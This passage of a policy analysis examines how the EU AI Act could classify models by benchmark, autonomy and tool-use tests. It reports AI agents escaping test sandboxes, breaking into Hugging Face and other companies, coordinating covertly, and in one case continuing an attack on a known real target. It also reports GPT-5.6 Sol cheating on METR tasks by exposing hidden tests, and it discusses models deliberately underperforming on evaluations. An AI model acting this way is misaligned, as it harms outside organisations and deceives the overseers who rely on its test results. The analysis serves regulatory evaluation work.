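None of the four tests requires a model to use a tool or carry out a long task. The model reads a question, reasons about it and gives one answer. If two models both matched GPT-4o's four results, both would score 0.99, even if one could work at a command line for hours, noticing and correcting its mistakes, while the other lost track after a few steps. The two would differ greatly in autonomy and tools, which the Commission must consider under Annex XIII.

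Hobbhahn and colleagues want the full basket to include at least one agent benchmark and preferably several. They suggest SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes real problems in software projects, and MLE-bench, in which it does machine-learning engineering. To limit the cost, they would use 50 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks and a shortened version of MLE-bench, and give every model the same basic tools.

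These additions would be of limited help. If two of six equally weighted benchmarks were agent tests, a model that gained 30 points on each of them would raise its average by only 10 points. Scoring 15 points lower on each of the other four would cancel that gain.

Principal component analysis could weaken the effect further, because it gives most weight to benchmarks that rank models in the same order as the rest. If tool-use skill began to vary independently of knowledge and reasoning, the agent tests would mainly affect the second component, which the score leaves out. Autonomy would then count least when a separate measure of it would be most informative. A regulator that wants autonomy to count should therefore look at agent results separately or choose the weights itself.

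### Screening and updates

Agent benchmarks are also the most expensive part of the basket. Hobbhahn and colleagues would spare weaker models the cost by screening them in three steps, with cut-offs that they offer only as illustrations:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 percent is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent.
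3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks, including the agent tests, and calculates the overall score.

The first step would remove 19 of the 33 models in the table. If one low result is enough to end testing at the second step, 11 models would reach the third. Most providers already run MMLU-Pro, so the screening would add almost no work for many of them.

Testing in this order could miss capable agents. A company could train a small model specifically to operate computers, and that model might fail the academic questions in the first step and never take an agent test. Providers might also deliberately lower their models' scores, which is easier in agent tests than in question sets with a fixed procedure.

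Every six months, the regulator would replace outdated benchmarks, move the threshold and revise the instructions for running the tests. As the threshold rises, older models would drop out of the class, an effect that Hacker and colleagues criticize in the Act's relative definition. The schedule also fits badly with the Act's procedures, because if a delegated act contained the list of benchmarks, the normal period for objections would take up three of every six months. A more practical delegated act would establish the method and leave the list to guidelines, though the Commission might face a legal challenge over how much it had left out.

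### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Hobbhahn and colleagues use a strict definition, which requires the three best models to score within one percentage point of the maximum. The regulator could lower the maximum if the answer key contains errors.

Most of the original basket is no longer useful for comparing the best models. In the study's table, OpenAI's o3-mini had reached 97 percent on HumanEval and 95 percent on MATH-level-5, and Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might be saturated by May 2025. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that the top models scored between the high 80s and 90 percent on MMLU-Pro. These scores leave only small differences between models for a threshold to detect, though they don't meet the strict definition of saturation. GPQA-diamond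 had the most room for improvement, with a top score of 72 percent in the table, but models have probably closed most of that gap after nearly two years of rapid progress.

Agent benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024, because test material had ended up in training data (contamination). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The data company Scale AI had released this harder successor, which uses code that models had not yet seen, and described it in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, also adopted it for its public dashboard. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the public part has 731 tasks in several programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified has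 500, all in Python.

SWE-Bench Pro was also useful only briefly. The best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then had software engineers and AI agents check the tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention, while others accept incomplete solutions. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80 percent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and called for experienced developers to write new ones specifically for evaluating models.

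A benchmark can therefore go from hard to largely solved in eight months, only slightly longer than the interval between the proposed updates. The Commission would need to prepare replacements in advance and check the tasks before attaching legal duties to a score.

### A scale of difficulty instead of a basket

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, describe a method that handles saturation better. They use it to determine whether a model is general-purpose, but it could also help identify the most advanced models. They reject simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty, and because a ten-point gain means more when a model starts at 90 percent than when it starts at 30. This objection applies to the formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues, which gives every point on a benchmark the same value.

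The alternative is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in which a language model follows written rubrics to rate more than 16,000 test questions by how much each demands of particular mental abilities. A tested model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Evaluators can then replace easy questions with harder ones and keep the same scale.

On this scale, GPT-4o averages 3.90 and o1 averages 5.33. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averages 4.40, higher than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B (3.73). A capability test would therefore detect abilities in distilled models that the compute count misses.

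The scale is weakest at its highest levels. Burden and colleagues want to tie each level to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a task at level 3 and one in 100,000 a task at level 5. Nobody can test enough people to confirm the higher levels directly, so evaluators would have to extrapolate at the levels where the most advanced models now fall.

Autonomy is also missing from the main results. Burden and colleagues start from 14 abilities, including planning and acting, but recommend testing only four, which cover attention, language, abstraction and reasoning. A regulator interested in autonomy could add planning and acting to the test. Burden and colleagues also warn that tools can greatly extend what a model can do, so they recommend that evaluators decide in advance which tools to provide and give every model the same ones.

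### What industry asked for

Microsoft asked the Commission to offer a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, which it also wanted to raise to 10^26, in a 2025 paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the German economics ministry, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. Microsoft considers capability evaluations the best measure in principle, but it argues that benchmarks saturate, developers keep replacing them, and no standard procedure exists. A company therefore could not be sure of its legal position if that depended entirely on benchmarks.

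An optional test would mostly remove models from the class. Providers of large models with modest results would choose the capability test, while providers of small models with excellent results would prefer the compute count. If the aim is to find capable models that the compute count misses, the Commission must be able to apply the test without the provider's consent.

A draft of the Code of Practice would have excused modified models from some safety work if they scored no higher than the original model on any general benchmark. Microsoft proposed that meeting this condition in a majority of six capability categories should be enough. The categories include "autonomy, planning and tool use", reasoning, long inputs and software engineering. A company could then make a model much more autonomous and still meet the benchmark condition, as long as the model did not improve in four of the other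 categories. Other conditions in the draft might have caught such a change, but requiring only a majority is a poor safeguard when the concern is one particular ability.

Relying on compute also creates uncertainty. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, warned that a rigid compute threshold could misidentify which companies the law covers. AFME, which represents financial firms, pointed out that companies that modify a model depend on the original provider for its classification. Public benchmarks have an advantage over a compute figure that only the provider knows, because anyone with sufficient access to a model can run them. The AI Office has called compute an "imperfect proxy" and was looking for alternatives that are relatively easy to apply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

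### Safety benchmarks

Even a perfect measure of general capability would not show how dangerous a model is. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a highly capable model may pose little risk, while a model well behind the frontier may still help people carry out cyberattacks. Safety benchmarks try to measure risk more directly, for example by testing whether a model complies with dangerous requests. Vanschoren proposes considering both capability and safety results when classifying models.

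Safety benchmarks are less developed than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks quite mature but says those for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks cover only a narrow problem, and developers have no common standard for running them.

Safety benchmarks also fit the Act less easily. Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities, and a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. Since safeguards do not exempt a model, a good safety result would not remove it from the systemic-risk class, but a bad one could support designation.

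Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first take inexpensive capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score above a set level, or that companies intend for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then take more demanding safety tests. A warning sign in the first tier could also keep a model under examination, so this arrangement might catch the small, specialised agent that the three-step screening would miss.

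For loss of control, Vanschoren's main example is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks an AI agent can complete on its own with 50 percent reliability. The time horizon reflects autonomous ability more than harmful behaviour, so Vanschoren is treating autonomy as a sign of risk, whereas Annex XIII lists it among a model's capabilities.

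## Testing autonomy and tool use

People use "autonomy" and "tools" to refer to four different things, so METR's time horizon measures only part of what they mean. Autonomous ability is how long and difficult a task a model can complete without human help when it has suitable tools. Tool-use skill is how well it chooses and operates them. Permitted autonomy is how much a deployed system may do without human approval. Tool access is the set of tools connected to the system.

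### One model in three products

Suppose a company sells the same model in three forms. The first is a chat window, where the model can only write answers. The second is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer but must ask before it deletes anything or publishes code. The third is an agent that works overnight on a server, also has a browser and an email account, and never needs approval.

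| | Chat window | Coding agent with approvals | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ability | Same | Same | Same |
| Tool-use skill | Same | Same | Same |
| Tool access | None | Command line, file editor | Command line, file editor, browser, email |
| Permitted autonomy | Answers only | Acts alone except on risky steps | Acts alone throughout |

Only tool access and permitted autonomy differ. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) counts only the trained parameters and architecture as part of the model. On that definition, ability and skill belong to the model and stay the same as long as its parameters do. Further training for overnight work could change both.

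An evaluator who could test a model only through a chat window would learn little about its autonomy or tool use, because written answers alone don't show whether the model can work at a command line for hours.

A system can also be permitted more autonomy than its model can handle, so permitted autonomy does not show how well the system can do a job. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost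 more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

### What the autonomy scales measure

Most published scales of agent autonomy describe permission. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

1. Operator: the user directs every action.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point.
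3. Consultant: the agent leads but asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk situation or needs approval.
5. Observer: the user can monitor the agent and switch it off in an emergency, but has no other involvement.

The chat window above would be at level 1, the coding agent at level 4 and the unattended agent at level 5, although all three contain the same model. Feng and colleagues' examples also show that the levels depend little on ability. The paper places Devin, a commercial coding agent, at level 4 and Voyager, a 2023 program that plays the video game Minecraft, at level 5. Voyager uses GPT-4, which current models far surpass.

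*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines another five levels, AL0 to AL4, by how people and AI share authority over the work. These levels also describe permitted autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to one with ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. It uses the levels of Feng and colleagues to sort companies' in-house agents by risk, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can support regulation. But a driving level describes a complete automated driving system, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk class applies to a model, which is one component of a system.

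A scale that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 links how much autonomy an AI is permitted to what it is able to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, explains that this one runs up to a fully autonomous AI, and that Morris and colleagues expect the higher levels to become possible as capabilities progress. The comparison also shows that two scales use "consultant" for different parties, which could mislead anyone drafting rules. At level 2 of the Morris scale, the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it, while at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the user, and the agent takes the lead.

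*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy separately from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, roughly how much an agent can affect its surroundings, depends partly on tool access, while goal complexity is closer to autonomous ability. This framework comes nearest to separating the four meanings, but it too describes finished agents, so an evaluator who wants to compare models has to give them tasks.

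### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, reports a model's 50 percent horizon in terms of the time an expert needs for the task. METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the model to a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to the chance of success.

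With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, an illustrative value, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.6 × d))

P is the chance of success and d is the number of doublings from the horizon to the task's length. d is negative for tasks shorter than the horizon.

If a model has a horizon of 120 minutes, an eight-hour task (480 minutes) is two doublings longer. The exponent is therefore 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 3.32), or about 23 percent. The same formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. Success must then be four times as likely as failure, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 24 minutes long.

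| Length of task for a human expert | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

A "two-hour" model is therefore reliable only on much shorter tasks, and the slope determines how much shorter. With a slope of 1.2, the model would succeed on 80 percent of 54-minute tasks but only 8 percent of eight-hour tasks.

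A regulator that cares about reliability might prefer the 80 percent horizon, but this is not an independent measurement. According to METR's January 2026 note on the method's limitations, the curve has only two parameters, so METR cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. In the example above, that horizon would be about 36 seconds.

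A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent works. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. Joining short tasks together does not make a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that can be understood only in light of the earlier ones.

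A model with a 50 percent horizon of a given length can succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Human working time is an imperfect guide to what is difficult for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming a constant slope. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 24-minute figure in the worked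 example is in the flat range, which would be a poor place for a legal threshold because a small difference in performance there can shift the estimate a long way.

### The latest horizons

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest time horizon METR had measured at the start of 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

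| Model | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra, on newer tasks | about one working week | not given |

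The three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from METR's June 2026 evaluation. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

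*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a threshold written in hours would go out of date even faster than the 10^25 figure. Comparing each model with a reference model, as Hobbhahn and colleagues do for their capability score, would avoid this problem.

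### Why long horizons are hard to measure

An evaluator needs plenty of tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The best models now solve most of METR's older tasks, so this estimate depends on a few very long ones. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The following month, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

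Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. The larger task set METR released in January 2026 included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. According to Faisal, the human times for the tasks METR added in November are also mostly estimates.

With so few informative tasks, statistical choices matter more. METR's March 2026 post on modelling assumptions describes a correction to the curve-fitting that reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and older models' by less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, examines the times people took to complete the tasks. METR uses only successful attempts, and accounting for the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference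 between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

These errors matter less if the regulator only needs to know whether one model matches another. A mistake in the human time for a task affects every model that attempts it, so much of the error cancels out in a comparison. The definition of high-impact capabilities requires this kind of comparison. The errors would matter much more under a rule that attached legal duties to a horizon of, say, 40 hours.

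METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people METR times know as little about the project as a new employee would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

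Naam's exact ratios are uncertain because both sides of the comparison involve estimates, but METR has found the same tendency. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. Faisal reports that, in the November update, METR asked models to design evaluations it could use in its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations good enough. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out well-specified technical work alone, such as some kinds of cyberattack, but weaker evidence that it can handle tasks that depend on judgement or on dealing with people.

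### How much the test setup matters

Each horizon describes a model in a particular scaffold, with a particular limit on how long it may run. Isolating the effect of that setup would require changing only the scaffold or the limit while keeping the model and the tasks the same. METR's remeasurement in January 2026 changed the tasks and the testing infrastructure together. METR's estimates rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35 and 57 percent for two versions of GPT-4. The new tasks could account for much of this. Even so, a routine update to the test could move a provider from one side of a nearby legal threshold to the other.

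Results can differ even more between test sets. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates time horizons on a separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks, using a language model to estimate how long each task would take a person. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's figure. The different tasks and the different source of human times could both contribute to the gap.

The scaffold can also affect the result by changing how often a model cheats. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task's instructions both influence this. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270, depending on how cheating was treated. A few words in the instructions might therefore change a horizon a great deal, although METR has not published a figure for that effect.

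Token limits affect results because an agent that runs out of tokens partway through a task fails it, however well it was doing. DeepSeek's R1 failed even exam-style questions this way. METR checks after each evaluation whether the model had a large enough token budget. A regulator would have to do the same, and would also have to specify the model's reasoning effort, since many models have several settings.

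METR chooses a scaffold for each model. It tries out candidates, including general-purpose scaffolds and the developers' own coding products, Claude Code and Codex, on a small set of development tasks. It fixes any failures unrelated to the model's ability, then runs the full evaluation on separate tasks so that it can't tune the scaffold to them.

### The same tools for every model

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement for the EU, in which every model gets the same three tools:

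- a command line, for running programs and managing files;
- Python, for writing and running code;
- an editing tool, for changing part of a file without rewriting all of it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted a setup that any developer could reasonably provide, that was not tailored to one benchmark, and that did not leave models far below their potential. It need not get the best performance from a model, because the aim is to find relative differences. The regulator could supply a ready-made version in Inspect, an open-source testing framework, though its basic agent lacked good editing tools when they wrote. They would update the tools conservatively as agents develop, without falling far behind the state of the art.

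A standard tool set largely resolves the ambiguity in Annex XIII over "the tools it has access to", because every model in the test has the same tools. Every model also works without human approval, so differences in the results reflect autonomous ability and tool-use skill, which are both properties of the model. However, the results don't separate the two. A model that keeps mistyping commands and one that forgets its plan may fail the same tasks, and the evaluator would have to read the records of their work to tell them apart.

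The choice of tools also favours programmers' work. Without a browser, the test would miss much of what a model trained to operate websites can do. A model might also do worse with generic tools than with those its developer trained it to use. OpenAI evidently thought its own scaffold, Codex, worth testing, since it gave METR a guide to setting it up for the evaluation of Sol.

Testing all models with the same setup is fair enough for ranking them under Article 51(1)(a), provided that the tools suit most of them. But when the Commission considers designating a particular model because of what it could do in the world, it needs to know how the model performs with the best scaffold a downstream company could reasonably build, and a low score with three basic tools would not show that.

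### Deliberately low scores

Providers of models near the threshold have a reason to want low scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish two ways to get them. In strategic underperformance, the provider makes the model less competent, either in general or on the one benchmark that would reduce its overall score the most. In strategic under-elicitation, the provider does not change the model but tests it in a way that fails to show what it can do.

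Question-and-answer tests leave little room for under-elicitation. For GPQA-diamond, for example, the proposed procedure has the model reason step by step without seeing worked examples, fixes the randomness of its answers, and averages three runs. An agent test involves many more decisions, because the tester must also write the instructions, describe the tools, decide how much of a long output the model sees, set the running limit and choose what happens after an error. A provider could make a slightly unhelpful choice at each point and defend each one as reasonable. A long task requires many steps in a row to go right, so small handicaps can add up to a much lower score.

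Under-elicitation can also happen by accident, which makes the deliberate kind hard to prove. METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. A careless evaluator who recorded those runs as failures would produce the same low score as a dishonest one.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest forbidding providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and relying on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to expose violations. The regulator could also keep some questions hidden. They expect reputation to help as well, since customers use the same benchmarks to choose models and a low score makes a product look weak. That deterrent seems weaker for agent tests, because a provider could advertise a high score from its own scaffold and submit a low one from a plainer setup. The regulator should at least ask for both scores.

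Their most useful rule is that the regulator's result takes precedence if the regulator gets substantially better performance "with the same methods" that the provider said it used. This is a sensible burden of proof, because the regulator has to show only a better result, not bad faith. But the rule doesn't cover a provider that honestly reports using a poor scaffold, because a regulator that does better with a good scaffold has not used the same methods. A compulsory tool set with fixed limits would close most of this gap. Alternatively, the rule could cover any setup that a competent downstream developer might use.

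Either version needs a provision on cheating. If the higher result always counted, GPT-5.6 Sol would have a time horizon of more than 270 hours, mostly because of answers it got by cheating. METR's practice of counting detected cheating as failure is a reasonable default, although it may understate what a model could do if it attempted the task honestly.

A model might also deliberately underperform without its provider's involvement. METR observed that Sol was considerably aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The misconduct METR reported in the tests was cheating to score higher, but a model that can recognise a test could in principle lower its score instead. Neither a standard tool set nor a rule about the provider's methods would prevent that.

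All of this depends on the regulator running its own tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full time-horizon evaluation, and has not measured some important models because it lacked capacity. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. The Commission's small evaluation unit could not run full agent tests on every model that might qualify, so it would need a way to choose which providers' results to check.

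## The case for letting autonomy or tool access decide

Testing a model's autonomy takes weeks of staff time, while estimating its training compute takes a short calculation, so the Commission needs good reasons to let autonomy or tool access decide a designation. Supporters can argue that agents cause harm without human help, that some capable agents fall below the compute threshold, that tools make up for less training, and that decisions need to be predictable. These arguments vary in strength, and most support using autonomy as a test more than they support using tool access.

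### Harm without a person at each step

A chatbot can explain how to break into a computer network, but a person still has to do it. That takes time and skill, and the person may lose interest or have second thoughts. An agent with a command line and an internet connection can carry out the steps itself, and one operator can run thousands of agents at once. The amount of harm then depends less on how many skilled people are willing to cause it.

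Agents also make a common safeguard, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, less effective. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, argues that such filters suit a model that answers a prompt and then stops. But an agent can cause harm through a series of actions that each look innocent. The Code of Practice already lists the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods and evade human oversight among the sources of systemic risk.

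In 2026, agents from three leading companies got into outside organisations' systems without anyone telling them to attack those organisations. The most serious case began while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their closed test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

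OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began to divide the work. Over several days they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They were looking for answers to the test problems, many of which no OpenAI model had solved, but the break-in did not raise their scores. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before anyone knew which model was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents only on 20 July.

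OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. It continued its attack after recognising that the company was real.
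- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was online.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during a test run by Irregular, the outside firm also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the model stopped once it recognised the companies were real. Google said the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

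In these incidents, the models completed long series of steps against real targets with no person directing them, which is good evidence of ability. The incidents are poor evidence of how often a commercial agent would attack anyone, because the evaluators had given the models tasks that involved breaking into computers, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. However, the first route to classification depends on ability, and the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for an exemption.

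The incidents also expose a weakness in tool access as a criterion. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet connection, and Irregular said that Gemini was not supposed to have one, but both connections were open by mistake. If the Commission had classified these models by the tools their evaluators thought were connected, it would have recorded no internet access. The mistake would not have affected a test of autonomous ability.

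### Whether the threshold missed these models

A test of autonomy would not have changed the classification of the models in these incidents if their training had already passed 10^25 operations, and it almost certainly had. The three companies do not publish their training compute, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, and the 2026 models are far more capable.

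The Commission's actions support the same conclusion. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Brussels has also acknowledged the absence of an incident report that OpenAI should have filed after its models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public service for sharing software. Only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, so the Commission evidently regards OpenAI as one. That does not establish the status of every test model involved, but it makes it hard to argue that the compute threshold let these companies escape the rules.

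The legal gap in these cases concerns timing. Some of the models were still in testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes prototypes that have not reached the market. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market. Adding autonomy to the classification test would not settle whether the duties apply before a model reaches the market.

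The incidents are more useful as a warning about other models. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Some of the break-ins also took little skill. Anthropic reports that Claude used basic techniques, and Gemini got into one of the companies by guessing passwords. A smaller model might do the same if it were persistent enough.

However, if many ordinary models can do this, it is harder to call the danger "specific to" high-impact capabilities, as the Act requires. Hacker and colleagues support a reading under which the danger would still count if advanced models made a successful attack significantly more likely or more severe. The best evidence for that is how long the models kept going and how well they recovered from setbacks, and a test of autonomous ability measures roughly those things.

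Testing one agent at a time would still miss part of the danger. According to OpenAI, sharing discoveries and computing power made the agents far more capable together than any was alone. Annex XIII lists scalability alongside autonomy, so the Commission could ask evaluators to test groups of agents as well. There is little guidance to build on. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the Code of Practice acknowledges risks from interactions between agents but does not explain what providers should do about them.

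### Capable agents below the threshold

Showing that the compute threshold misses capable agents requires examples of models trained with less than 10^25 operations that still do well on long tasks. The best candidates are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Zhipu AI (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen) have published the parameter and token counts of several of their models, so anyone can estimate the training compute at six operations per active parameter per token.

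The table lists the results next to the scores developers reported on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. The token counts include later rounds of pre-training where developers disclosed them.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | July 2025 | 35 billion | 7.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.6% |
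| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | 16.6 trillion | 3.7 × 10^24 | 73.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 76.8% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 79.0% |
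| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 80.6% |

Every estimate is below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent in November 2025. Five months later, DeepSeek-V4-Flash came within two points of that score with about a quarter of the compute that triggers the presumption. The scores also follow compute only loosely, since V4-Flash outscored four models that used more.

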